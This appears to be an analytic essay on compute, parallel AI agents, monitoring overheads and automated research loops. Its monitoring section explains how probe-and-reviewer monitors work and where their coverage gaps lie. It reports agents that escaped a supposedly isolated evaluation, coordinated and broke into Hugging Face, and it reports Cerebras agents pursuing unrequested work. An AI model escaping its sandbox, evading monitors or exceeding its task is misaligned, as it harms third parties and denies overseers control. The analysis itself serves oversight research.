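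These results are a better guide to dividing a fixed amount of compute than to using new chips. Teams used part of their fixed budget on messages, while a single agent could use all of it on the task. A company with extra chips could use them for the messages without reducing the compute available for the task. Kim and colleagues also measured success but not speed, so a team that reached the same score in half the time would appear no better. And the tasks were small, with an average budget of 4,800 tokens, compared with the 140 million that Carlini's agents wrote.

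The study tested teams of at most nine agents, and one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. A larger team could use more tokens per agent and still finish sooner. Sumner's use of 64 agents suggests that much larger teams can be useful when the work comes in separate pieces.

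### How far can work be divided?

The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that the gains from running more agents in parallel could determine how much automated research speeds up technology (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). He points out that a second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that makes the same discoveries adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and combine the results.

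Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever allows research effort to be used in parallel, such as simulators that let engineers test many designs at once, or software that coordinates teams of agents. In his model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or this technology. He thinks effort has usually been scarcer, but that this could change if AI supplies a rapidly growing number of researchers.

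He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, progress accelerates as standard models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than effort grows but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

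Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, shows why there is a limit for any given task. Let s be the share of the work that consists of steps that must follow one another, and suppose n agents divide the rest equally. Compared with a single agent, they finish faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

| Number of agents | Speed-up if 1% is sequential | If 10% is sequential | If 50% is sequential |
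|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Suppose a task would take one agent 100 hours, 10 of which are spent on steps that must be done in order. A hundred agents can split the other 90 hours of work and finish it in 54 minutes, so the whole task takes them just under 11 hours. Adding more agents could save at most those 54 minutes. This calculation leaves out the time agents spend coordinating, so real teams reach their limit sooner.

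Amdahl's law supports Trammell's claim of a ceiling at any given time, but it assumes a fixed sequential share, which people can sometimes reduce a great deal. When Carlini's agents were all stuck on the Linux kernel, the task was in effect entirely sequential. His test with GCC made much of it parallel within the same two-week project. That was an improvement in parallelization technology, but it depended on having a working compiler as a reference. A team building something entirely new may have no such reference.

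Faster agents also help, because they shorten the sequential part of a task. In Epoch AI's simplified model of a Blackwell rack, serving fewer requests at once can make each one 22 times as fast without reducing total output, so the same hardware could run 2,200 slow agents or 100 fast ones. If 10% of a task is sequential, the 2,200 slow agents would finish it about 10 times as fast as one slow agent. The 100 fast ones would finish it about 200 times as fast (22 from speed × 9.2 from working in parallel). The 22-fold speedup applies only to the time agents spend writing, not to the time they spend waiting for a test or a machine-learning experiment to finish.

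AI researchers could be easier to coordinate than people, since new instances can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records immediately. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

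The computer scientist Andrew Ng is more optimistic. In *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, he predicts that the number of agents that can work productively in parallel will be "very high". This is compatible with Trammell's view, because there could still be a limit at any given time. What matters in Trammell's model is how fast that limit rises. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied this. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined research problem and observing when the extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way.

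### From code written to products released

Even if agents can divide the coding perfectly, people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches users. The researchers combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their use of AI tools. They compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not.

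In one study, autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved code changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Four large app marketplaces had a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

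The study is not a randomised experiment, and some developers may adopt a new tool just before starting a busy project. A commit is also a loose measure of work, since agents may save their changes in smaller pieces than people do. Part of the drop from 180% to 30% could therefore come from the measure.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number indicates how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means that they mostly need each other. In the standard formula that economists use for such cases, with AI effort A and human effort H given equal weight, output is:

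(0.5 × A^−3 + 0.5 × H^−3)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Raising AI effort to 2.8, a 180% increase, raises output by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26% if people did no more than before. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration. If AI effort had three quarters of the weight, the limit would be 59%. The formula also treats the division of labour as fixed, so the limit would rise if agents learned to do more of the work that people do now.

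Bun had a similar delay between writing and release. Sumner's agents began on 3 May 2026, and he merged the finished code into the main version on 14 May. Anthropic started using it in Claude Code on 17 June. On 8 July, after 11 rounds of security review, it was still available to ordinary users only as a test version. If unlimited agents had cut the 11 days of coding to zero, reaching that point would have taken 55 days instead of 66.

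## What does constant monitoring by AI cost?

Monitoring an AI system with other AI adds between about 1% and 25% to the compute the system uses, according to figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. The amount depends mainly on how much of the activity the monitor checks and how large the monitor is. With enough chips, a company can check everything its agents do, but it still needs people to deal with the alerts.

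### What monitors do

AI companies use monitors mostly to watch other AI. Some monitors check conversations between a chatbot and its users for dangerous requests, such as requests for help with chemical weapons. Others read an agent's reasoning and tool use for signs that it is deceiving people or accessing systems without permission.

Monitors can also look for faults in software and networks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans for the company's models to continuously test the security of its research systems with simulated attacks.

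People can do this kind of checking too, but they usually have time only for a sample. Bun's original code had about 535,000 lines, or 5.4 million tokens at ten tokens per line. By the earlier estimate for short requests, a model running on one Blackwell rack could read all of it and write 1,000 tokens of comments for every 8,000 it read, using about two seconds of the rack's capacity. A company could afford to repeat this after every change to the code. A subtle fault may take far more compute to find, because an agent might have to run the program many times to test its guesses.

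### The cost rule

A simple rule gives the compute that monitoring adds, as a fraction of what the watched system uses:

added compute = share of activity checked × monitor's cost relative to the system watched

The relative compute of monitoring is the compute needed to check a piece of activity, divided by the compute the watched system used to produce it. If this ratio is a tenth and the monitor checks half of the system's tokens, monitoring adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% to the system's compute use.

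Dean used the same numbers in his forecast for *AI 2027* and called them a "very rough heuristic". He estimated the share of the leading company's compute that would go to monitoring by adding the shares used to serve customers and to run AI researchers, then dividing by 20. The table compares the results of this rule with the figures he published. It also shows what the rule gives if monitors cover all of the company's internal work, including experiments and the production of training data.

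| Period | Customers and AI researchers ÷ 20 | Customers and all internal work ÷ 20 | Dean's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 2% |
| 2026 | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 1.3% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Last quarter of 2027 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 4% |

The stated rule roughly reproduces the figures up to 2026, but for late 2027 it gives 1% instead of the published 4%. Monitoring all internal work would account for the difference. Dean said that monitoring might become broader in later years, but he did not explain how he arrived at 4%.

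The growth is much larger in absolute terms. Dean's 2% in 2024 comes to about 5,000 H100e, and his 4% in late 2027 comes to 600,000. The 2027 figure is more than the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI used for all its inference in 2025.

### Why reading a transcript costs less than writing it

A monitor can process the tokens of a finished transcript in parallel (prefill), while the agent had to write them one at a time (decode). Decoding uses the chips less efficiently, and Epoch AI's figures for a Blackwell rack imply that an output token takes about four times as much chip time as an input token. A monitor that used the same model as the agent could therefore read the agent's output in about a quarter of the chip time the agent took to write it.

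The saving is smaller if the monitor also has to read everything the agent read. Suppose an agent reads ten new tokens from files and web pages for each one it writes. If reading a token takes one unit of compute and writing one takes four, the agent uses 14 units and the monitor uses 11, or nearly 80% as much. The real ratio is somewhat lower, because the agent has to fetch its long history from memory for every token it writes. Still, a company that wants cheap monitoring needs a smaller model or a monitor that skips some of the material.

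The compute that monitoring takes also depends on how often the monitor rereads the transcript from the beginning. Suppose an agent works for 100 turns and adds 1,000 tokens at each. A monitor that caches its earlier work reads 100,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads the whole transcript after every turn reads just over 5 million, about 50 times as many.

The cost of monitoring also depends on how much the monitor writes. A one-word verdict costs almost nothing, but a long explanation of every action could cost as much as the agent's own work.

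### What Anthropic pays for its classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, which checked inputs and outputs separately, increased compute costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the newer version, these drawbacks made the first version less practical to deploy.

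A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports a similar cost for an off-the-shelf monitor. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised inference costs by about 25%. If the filter checks everything, the cost rule implies that running Haiku as the filter costs about a quarter as much as running Sonnet.

The newer version adds only about 1%. It starts with a probe, a very small classifier that works on the numbers Claude computes anyway while it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which makes the final decision together with the probe. For two stages like these, the rule becomes:

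added compute = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

If the probe used no extra compute and the second stage used 25% as much as Claude per exchange, the probe could pass on 4% of exchanges and the system would add only 1% to Claude's compute. These figures are only examples, but they show why the first stage can raise many false alarms. Each one uses a little compute, and the user notices nothing unless the second stage also gets it wrong. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

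### What OpenAI pays to watch its agents

Agents are harder to monitor than chats because harm can build up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works on its own for very long periods. Each of the model's actions might look acceptable even when together they lead to something nobody would have approved, so the monitor follows the whole sequence. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

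OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor. The test was rough because the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way each time.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varied widely between workloads. That is four times Dean's 5%. By then, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its newer model Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

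The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. At the 20% rate, monitoring would take another 5% of the company's compute if the monitored work took a quarter of it, and 10% if the work took half. Altman said in an interview, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

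On 29 October, OpenAI published more details of its monitoring system. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system starts with probes that need little compute, much as Anthropic's does. A model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, another automated step compares the transcript with network records before alerting a person.

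OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag, to catch anything they missed. If the reviewer costs a fifth as much as the agent, this check adds only about 1% to the agent's cost. However, OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. This may be one reason OpenAI's overhead is so much higher than Anthropic's 1%. Another is that Anthropic's classifiers look for a narrow range of dangerous content, while OpenAI's monitors look for many kinds of misbehaviour in long sessions.

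The next table applies these overheads to the company with 100 chips and 500 agents, before and after it gains 900 more chips. Each figure is the number of agents the company could run if it monitored all of them.

| Monitoring overhead | Agents on 100 chips | Agents on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1% (Anthropic's newer classifiers) | 495 | 4,950 |
| 5% (Dean's rule) | 476 | 4,762 |
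| 20% (OpenAI's estimate) | 417 | 4,167 |
| 25% (Haiku filtering Sonnet) | 400 | 4,000 |

Extra chips let the company monitor its agents without running fewer of them, though the percentage overhead stays the same. At an overhead of 20%, it could monitor its original 500 agents with 20 of the new chips and use the other 880 to run more monitored agents.

A developer can also spend extra compute on the system being monitored. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that models generally become easier to monitor when they write longer chains of reasoning. Monitors that saw only this reasoning did surprisingly well compared with ones that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning gives the monitor more to read. It also takes more compute to generate, and the paper calls this kind of overhead a "monitorability tax".

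### How much activity goes unchecked

Monitoring uses less compute if it checks less of what the agents do. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes Anthropic's practice as of mid-July. Weaker models read transcripts of the company's internal AI use afterward, and for some of the traffic they read a random sample of 0.2%. At that rate, even a monitor that used as much compute as the agent would add only 0.2% to the total.

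But a single bad transcript then has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. There would have to be about 350 bad transcripts before the monitor was more likely than not to read even one. Sampling at this rate can measure a common problem but will probably miss a rare one.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much can happen when no such monitor is running. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents reached the internet from 8 July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages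 and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had monitors for misbehaving models at the time, but Diario TI reports that they were not active in these evaluations. OpenAI had concentrated on other uses it considered riskier. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools. By late October, its monitoring covered all such work for models at least as capable as Astra, and most of the work of somewhat weaker ones.

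When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face in the real incident. OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody has published an independent check. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a real case from September, in which a model in training found a way onto the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

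### More alerts than people can read

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents around the clock and each takes one action a minute. Together they take 43 million actions a day. If a monitor checks every action and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it sends people about 43,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, these would take 3,600 hours to check, or a day's work for 450 people.

If one action in a million is harmful and the monitor catches every harmful one, about 43 alerts a day would be correct. Staff would see 999 false alarms for each correct alert, and they might stop looking carefully.

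A company can use more compute to reduce the number of alerts people must review. If an agent investigates each alert and correctly dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 430 remain, which five people could handle. If each investigation uses as much compute as 100 ordinary actions, and the monitor flags about one action in 1,000, the investigations add about 10% to the company's compute use. But the agent can also dismiss real problems. If the monitor and the agent each catch 90% of them independently, only 81% reach a person.

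Judging whole sessions instead of single actions reduces the number of alerts further. With eight-hour sessions, the same agents produce 90,000 sessions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 90 alerts a day. But that rate would be harder to achieve, because a long session contains many more things that might look suspicious. A person would also need more than five minutes to understand each flagged session.

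Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors still alert staff only during working hours, except in its most advanced training runs, and that OpenAI has turned off alerts for internal use of Codex.

A correct alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents in the Hugging Face incident reached the internet, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to agents in the same kind of evaluation, which were using a software storage service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

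OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule, which requires staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes real warnings harder to dismiss, but it also makes false alarms take more staff time. If there were fifty false alarms a day and each took the full 30 minutes to check, one response team would need 25 hours to handle them.

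## Can automated research loops turn more compute into faster progress?

Automated research loops can turn more compute into faster progress on small, well-defined problems. In one test, an agent with 16 chips took 8 hours to reach a result that would have taken an estimated 72 hours on a single chip. In AI research as a whole, progress probably speeds up by much less than compute grows. Agents need chips both to run experiments and to reason, and nobody knows how far better ideas can make up for a shortage of experiments.

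### One turn of the loop

An automated research loop is an agent that repeatedly proposes a change, runs an experiment, and keeps or rejects the change. The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released in March 2026. Its agent tries to improve the training of a small language model.

Autoresearch has three main files. One prepares the training data and scores the results, and the agent cannot edit it. Another contains the model and its training code, which the agent is free to rewrite. The third contains written instructions. With one chip, a turn of the loop takes about six minutes:

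1. The agent reads the instructions and the earlier results, then edits the training code. For example, it might make the model wider or change how strongly each training step adjusts the weights.
2. The chip trains the model with the new code for exactly five minutes.
3. The scoring code measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before. The score is in bits per byte, and lower is better.
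4. If the score is good enough, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the old code.

The agent cannot edit the scoring code, so it cannot improve its results by making the test easier. The five-minute time limit keeps the experiments comparable. A larger model may learn more from each training step, but it completes fewer steps in that time, so it scores better only if the extra learning outweighs the lost steps.

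*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) described Karpathy's own run, in which the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, its training time fell by 11%.

The agent was improving a much simpler model, not itself. That model's training code was only 630 lines long, while the code for leading models is orders of magnitude longer. Karpathy thought extending the method to leading models was "just engineering". He expected developers to have swarms of agents tune small models, then test the most promising changes at larger and larger scales.

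Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, automated methods AI companies have used for years to choose a model's design and settings. AutoML systems tend to pick changes at random or by imitating evolution. Karpathy replied that his agent was far more powerful because it could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

### Sixteen chips instead of one

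By default, autoresearch runs one experiment at a time. The developers of SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running computing jobs on many chips, gave Claude Code access to 16 chips so it could run experiments in parallel. In about 8 hours, the agent submitted around 910 experiments, about 700 of which produced valid results. Its best score improved by 2.9%.

| Experiments so far | What the agent had mainly been testing | Best score (lower is better) |
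|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting point | 1.003 |
| 200 | Basic training settings | 0.981 |
| 420 | Wider models | 0.977 |
| 560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.975 |
| 700 | Settings of the optimiser, which adjusts the weights | 0.974 |
| 910 | Combinations of the remaining settings | Almost no further gain |

The extra chips also changed how the agent searched. With one chip, it would have had to test one change at a time and use each result to choose the next. With 16, it tested 10 to 13 changes at once. For example, it compared six model widths in a single five-minute round. It could also test all 12 combinations of three values of one setting and four of another, which reveals values that work better together than separately.

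With 16 chips, the agent completed about 90 experiments an hour, compared with about 10 on one chip. At the single-chip pace, 16 chips would have completed about 160, so some of the capacity went unused. The parallel run took 128 chip-hours (16 chips for 8 hours), compared with an estimated 72 for a single chip. Getting the result nine times faster therefore took about 1.8 times as much compute.

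However, SkyPilot only simulated the single-chip run. The ninefold speed-up equals the ratio of experiments per hour, so the simulation seems to assume that a single-chip agent would need about as many experiments. It might need fewer, because it could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, or more, if it gave up on a good idea after one bad result. SkyPilot's developers also had a reason to present the results favourably, since they were demonstrating their own tool.

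The mix of chips also affected the scores. Thirteen were H100s and three were H200s, which complete slightly more training steps in five minutes. Identical code scored about 0.005 better on an H200. If the agent measured the starting score on an H100 and the final one on an H200, about a sixth of the total improvement of 0.029 came from the faster chip.

The agent noticed this difference on its own and began testing ideas on the H100s, then repeating the best two or three on the H200s. Some rankings changed. One setting sometimes won on the H100s but consistently lost on the H200s, even though the H200s completed less than 10% more training steps. Results from a small experiment can therefore fail to hold in a slightly larger one.

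Three quarters of the improvement came from the first 200 experiments, and the last 200 added almost nothing. The agent would probably have reached the same plateau sooner with 160 chips. It would have needed longer training runs or new ideas about the model's design to get much further.

The whole run cost less than $300. About $260 paid for chips to run the experiments and $9 paid for Claude, so experiments took about 97% of the money. A developer would have gained little by giving this agent more inference compute without more chips for experiments.

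### Why better proposals save compute

Experiments use much more compute than the agent does, so an agent that proposes better experiments can save a lot of compute. *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026), by the chip maker Cerebras, compares two OpenAI models as researchers. Cerebras gave GPT-5.4 and the faster Codex-Spark six hours each on the same H100, with the same starting code.

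Codex-Spark made nearly twice as many proposals as GPT-5.4, but only 17% of them passed the test, compared with 67% of GPT-5.4's. At five minutes per run, Codex-Spark's 24 failed experiments used two hours of chip time, while GPT-5.4's four used 20 minutes.

The acceptance rate is an imperfect measure of quality, because an agent that makes small, safe changes will have more of them accepted than one that tries bold ideas. GPT-5.4, for example, raised the same setting in steps from 0.5 to 0.95. Cerebras also reported only one run per model. Both models found that the same part of the training schedule mattered most, which suggests that the improvement was real, but also that a second agent might have spent much of its time rediscovering what the first had found.

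Bad proposals cost much more in large experiments. At $2 per chip-hour, a failed five-minute run on one chip costs 17 cents, while a failed day-long run on 1,000 chips costs $48,000. If $1,000 of extra reasoning made the larger failure ten percentage points less likely, it would save $4,800 on average. More inference compute can therefore partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute, if the extra reasoning leads to better choices.

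An agent can also waste compute by working on the wrong problem. In another test, Cerebras asked agents to make a very large model run with a fifth of its normal memory. Left alone overnight, the agents began investigating how much of the model was needed to preserve its accuracy. They switched off parts of the model but kept them in memory, so the work saved no memory. They did find, usefully, that 37% of the model's specialised sub-networks were enough for 95% of uses. Without closer supervision, more chips would only have let them do more of this unrequested work. Cerebras kept the agents on task by giving each experiment a separate folder and checking on them more often.

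### What the laboratories report

The large AI developers also use agents for research, but most evidence about the results comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

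In January, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day at customer prices, twice what Apple reportedly let some of its engineers spend. Members in the top tenth by usage each used more than $7,000 worth a day.

Agents in the research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent per researcher running day and night. The figure measures running time, so eight hours spent on a failed task count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one.

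OpenAI also reported that agents succeeded at more of their tasks in July than in January. But a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, so its figures do not show how much of the increase was due to agents.

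*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects similar figures from Anthropic. The company's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions in April 2026, the model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

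Evidence from outside the companies is less favourable. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR study found that AI made experienced programmers slower, though it tested models from early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also cite four attempts at autonomous research by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, in which the models had trouble both choosing good ideas and carrying them out. None of these results measures how much faster a leading developer's research is moving today, but they give reason to expect the true effect to be smaller than the self-reported one.

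### Dividing chips between agents and experiments

A developer must split its research compute between running agents and running the experiments they propose. So far, experiments have used much more of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, leaving 10% for the final training runs of released models.

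There appears to be no public data on how much compute any developer spends on running AI for its own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have been 1% or less at the start, but we can't tell from this growth rate whether agents now take 5% of research compute or 50%.

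In the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean allocated about 35% of the leading company's compute in 2027 to experiments, 20% to generating training data, and about 6% to running the AI researchers. By his figures, the company would have about 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of the year. Its experiments would therefore use 5.25 million, or about nine for each of 600,000 AI researchers.

Each of these AI researchers would write 430 tokens a second, more than 50 times Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought. They would have only about a sixth of an H100e for experiments for every person's worth of thinking. They would therefore have far more time to plan each experiment than people do, but they could not test most of their ideas at large scale.

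An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers already have more experiments than chips to run them on. In August 2026, after signs that its new model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other work onto about 85% of the freed chips.

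### Can better ideas replace experiments?

Suppose AI gives a developer far more research labour but its stock of chips stays the same. Economists describe such cases with the same kind of formula as the earlier one for AI and human effort. If K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and the two have equal weight, the pace of research is:

(0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which was 0.25 in the earlier formula. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers cannot raise the pace of research past a certain limit. If σ is exactly 1, there is no limit, but each doubling of labour raises the pace by only about 41%.

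In the following table, both inputs start at 1 and experiment compute stays at 1. The figures show the pace of research relative to the starting point.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

The values in the rows between 0.5 and 1 are fairly close together with ten times the labour, but far apart with a thousand times. Data on today's research teams are therefore little help in predicting what would happen with millions of AI researchers.

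Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When one input becomes cheaper, companies buy more of it, especially if it can easily replace the other. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if compute and labour are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

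Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how many near-frontier experiments it could run, meaning trial runs close in size to a company's largest training runs. As the largest runs grew, these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

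Neither estimate is reliable. Both are based on 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some of the wages and chip types are guesses. When compute prices were calculated differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1.

The estimate near zero has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, so this assumption holds that number constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledged that the estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. The one-third ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, though the two sources may define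 training and experiments differently.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, argues that compute will not be the limiting factor for a long time. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. The paper came out a few months before Whitfill and Wu's, so it is not a reply to their estimates.

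Sceptics had relied on studies of other industries, such as an estimate for US manufacturing that puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) at about 0.7. That value would limit AI research to roughly six times its current pace. Forethought objected that such studies cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas the AI case involves a factor of a million. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, while AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

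Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. Forethought pointed out that algorithmic progress did not slow down. This suggests that progress doesn't depend only on near-frontier experiments, which need more compute as the largest models grow.

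This is good evidence against a σ of zero, since progress should have slowed if extra researchers were useless without more near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a value like 0.7, because the number of researchers was also growing fast and could have made up for part of the loss.

Forethought concluded that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because lower values imply a maximum pace it considered too slow. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a company could improve every part of its software, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Forethought found it implausible that these changes would produce less than a tenfold speed-up. This is an informed guess, based partly on conversations with AI researchers. Forethought estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which it defined as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective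 training compute in less than a year, without more hardware.

The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must, and the autoresearch results are mixed. Karpathy's 20 improvements also worked on a larger model, but SkyPilot's agent found settings whose ranking changed with less than 10% more training. Both used tiny models, so they don't show what would happen at the scale of a leading developer.

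### What a one-off increase in compute would buy

The formula treats its two inputs alike, so the table can also be read the other way round, as the effect of more experiment compute with the same labour. With a σ of 0.71, ten times the compute gives 2.4 times the pace. As a round figure, suppose that ten times the experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, and that every doubling has the same effect. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so each doubling multiplies research effort by:

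2.5^(1 ÷ 3.32) = 1.32

Doubling experiment compute would then increase research effort by about 30%. Colossus 1 added at most 30% to Anthropic's compute, which would increase research effort by up to 11% if Anthropic used the same share of its compute for experiments. A fourfold increase in experiment compute, equal to one year of growth at OpenAI's recent rate, would increase research effort by 74%.

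These gains are much smaller than those for unrelated tasks, where ten times the chips can do ten times the work. A developer that acquired more chips would also need more agents or people to plan the additional experiments. Agents cost little compared with the experiments, so the developer could increase both together. If compute and labour both rose tenfold, the formula would give ten times the research effort, but it leaves out coordination problems, so the real gain would be smaller.

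### Does the feedback sustain itself?

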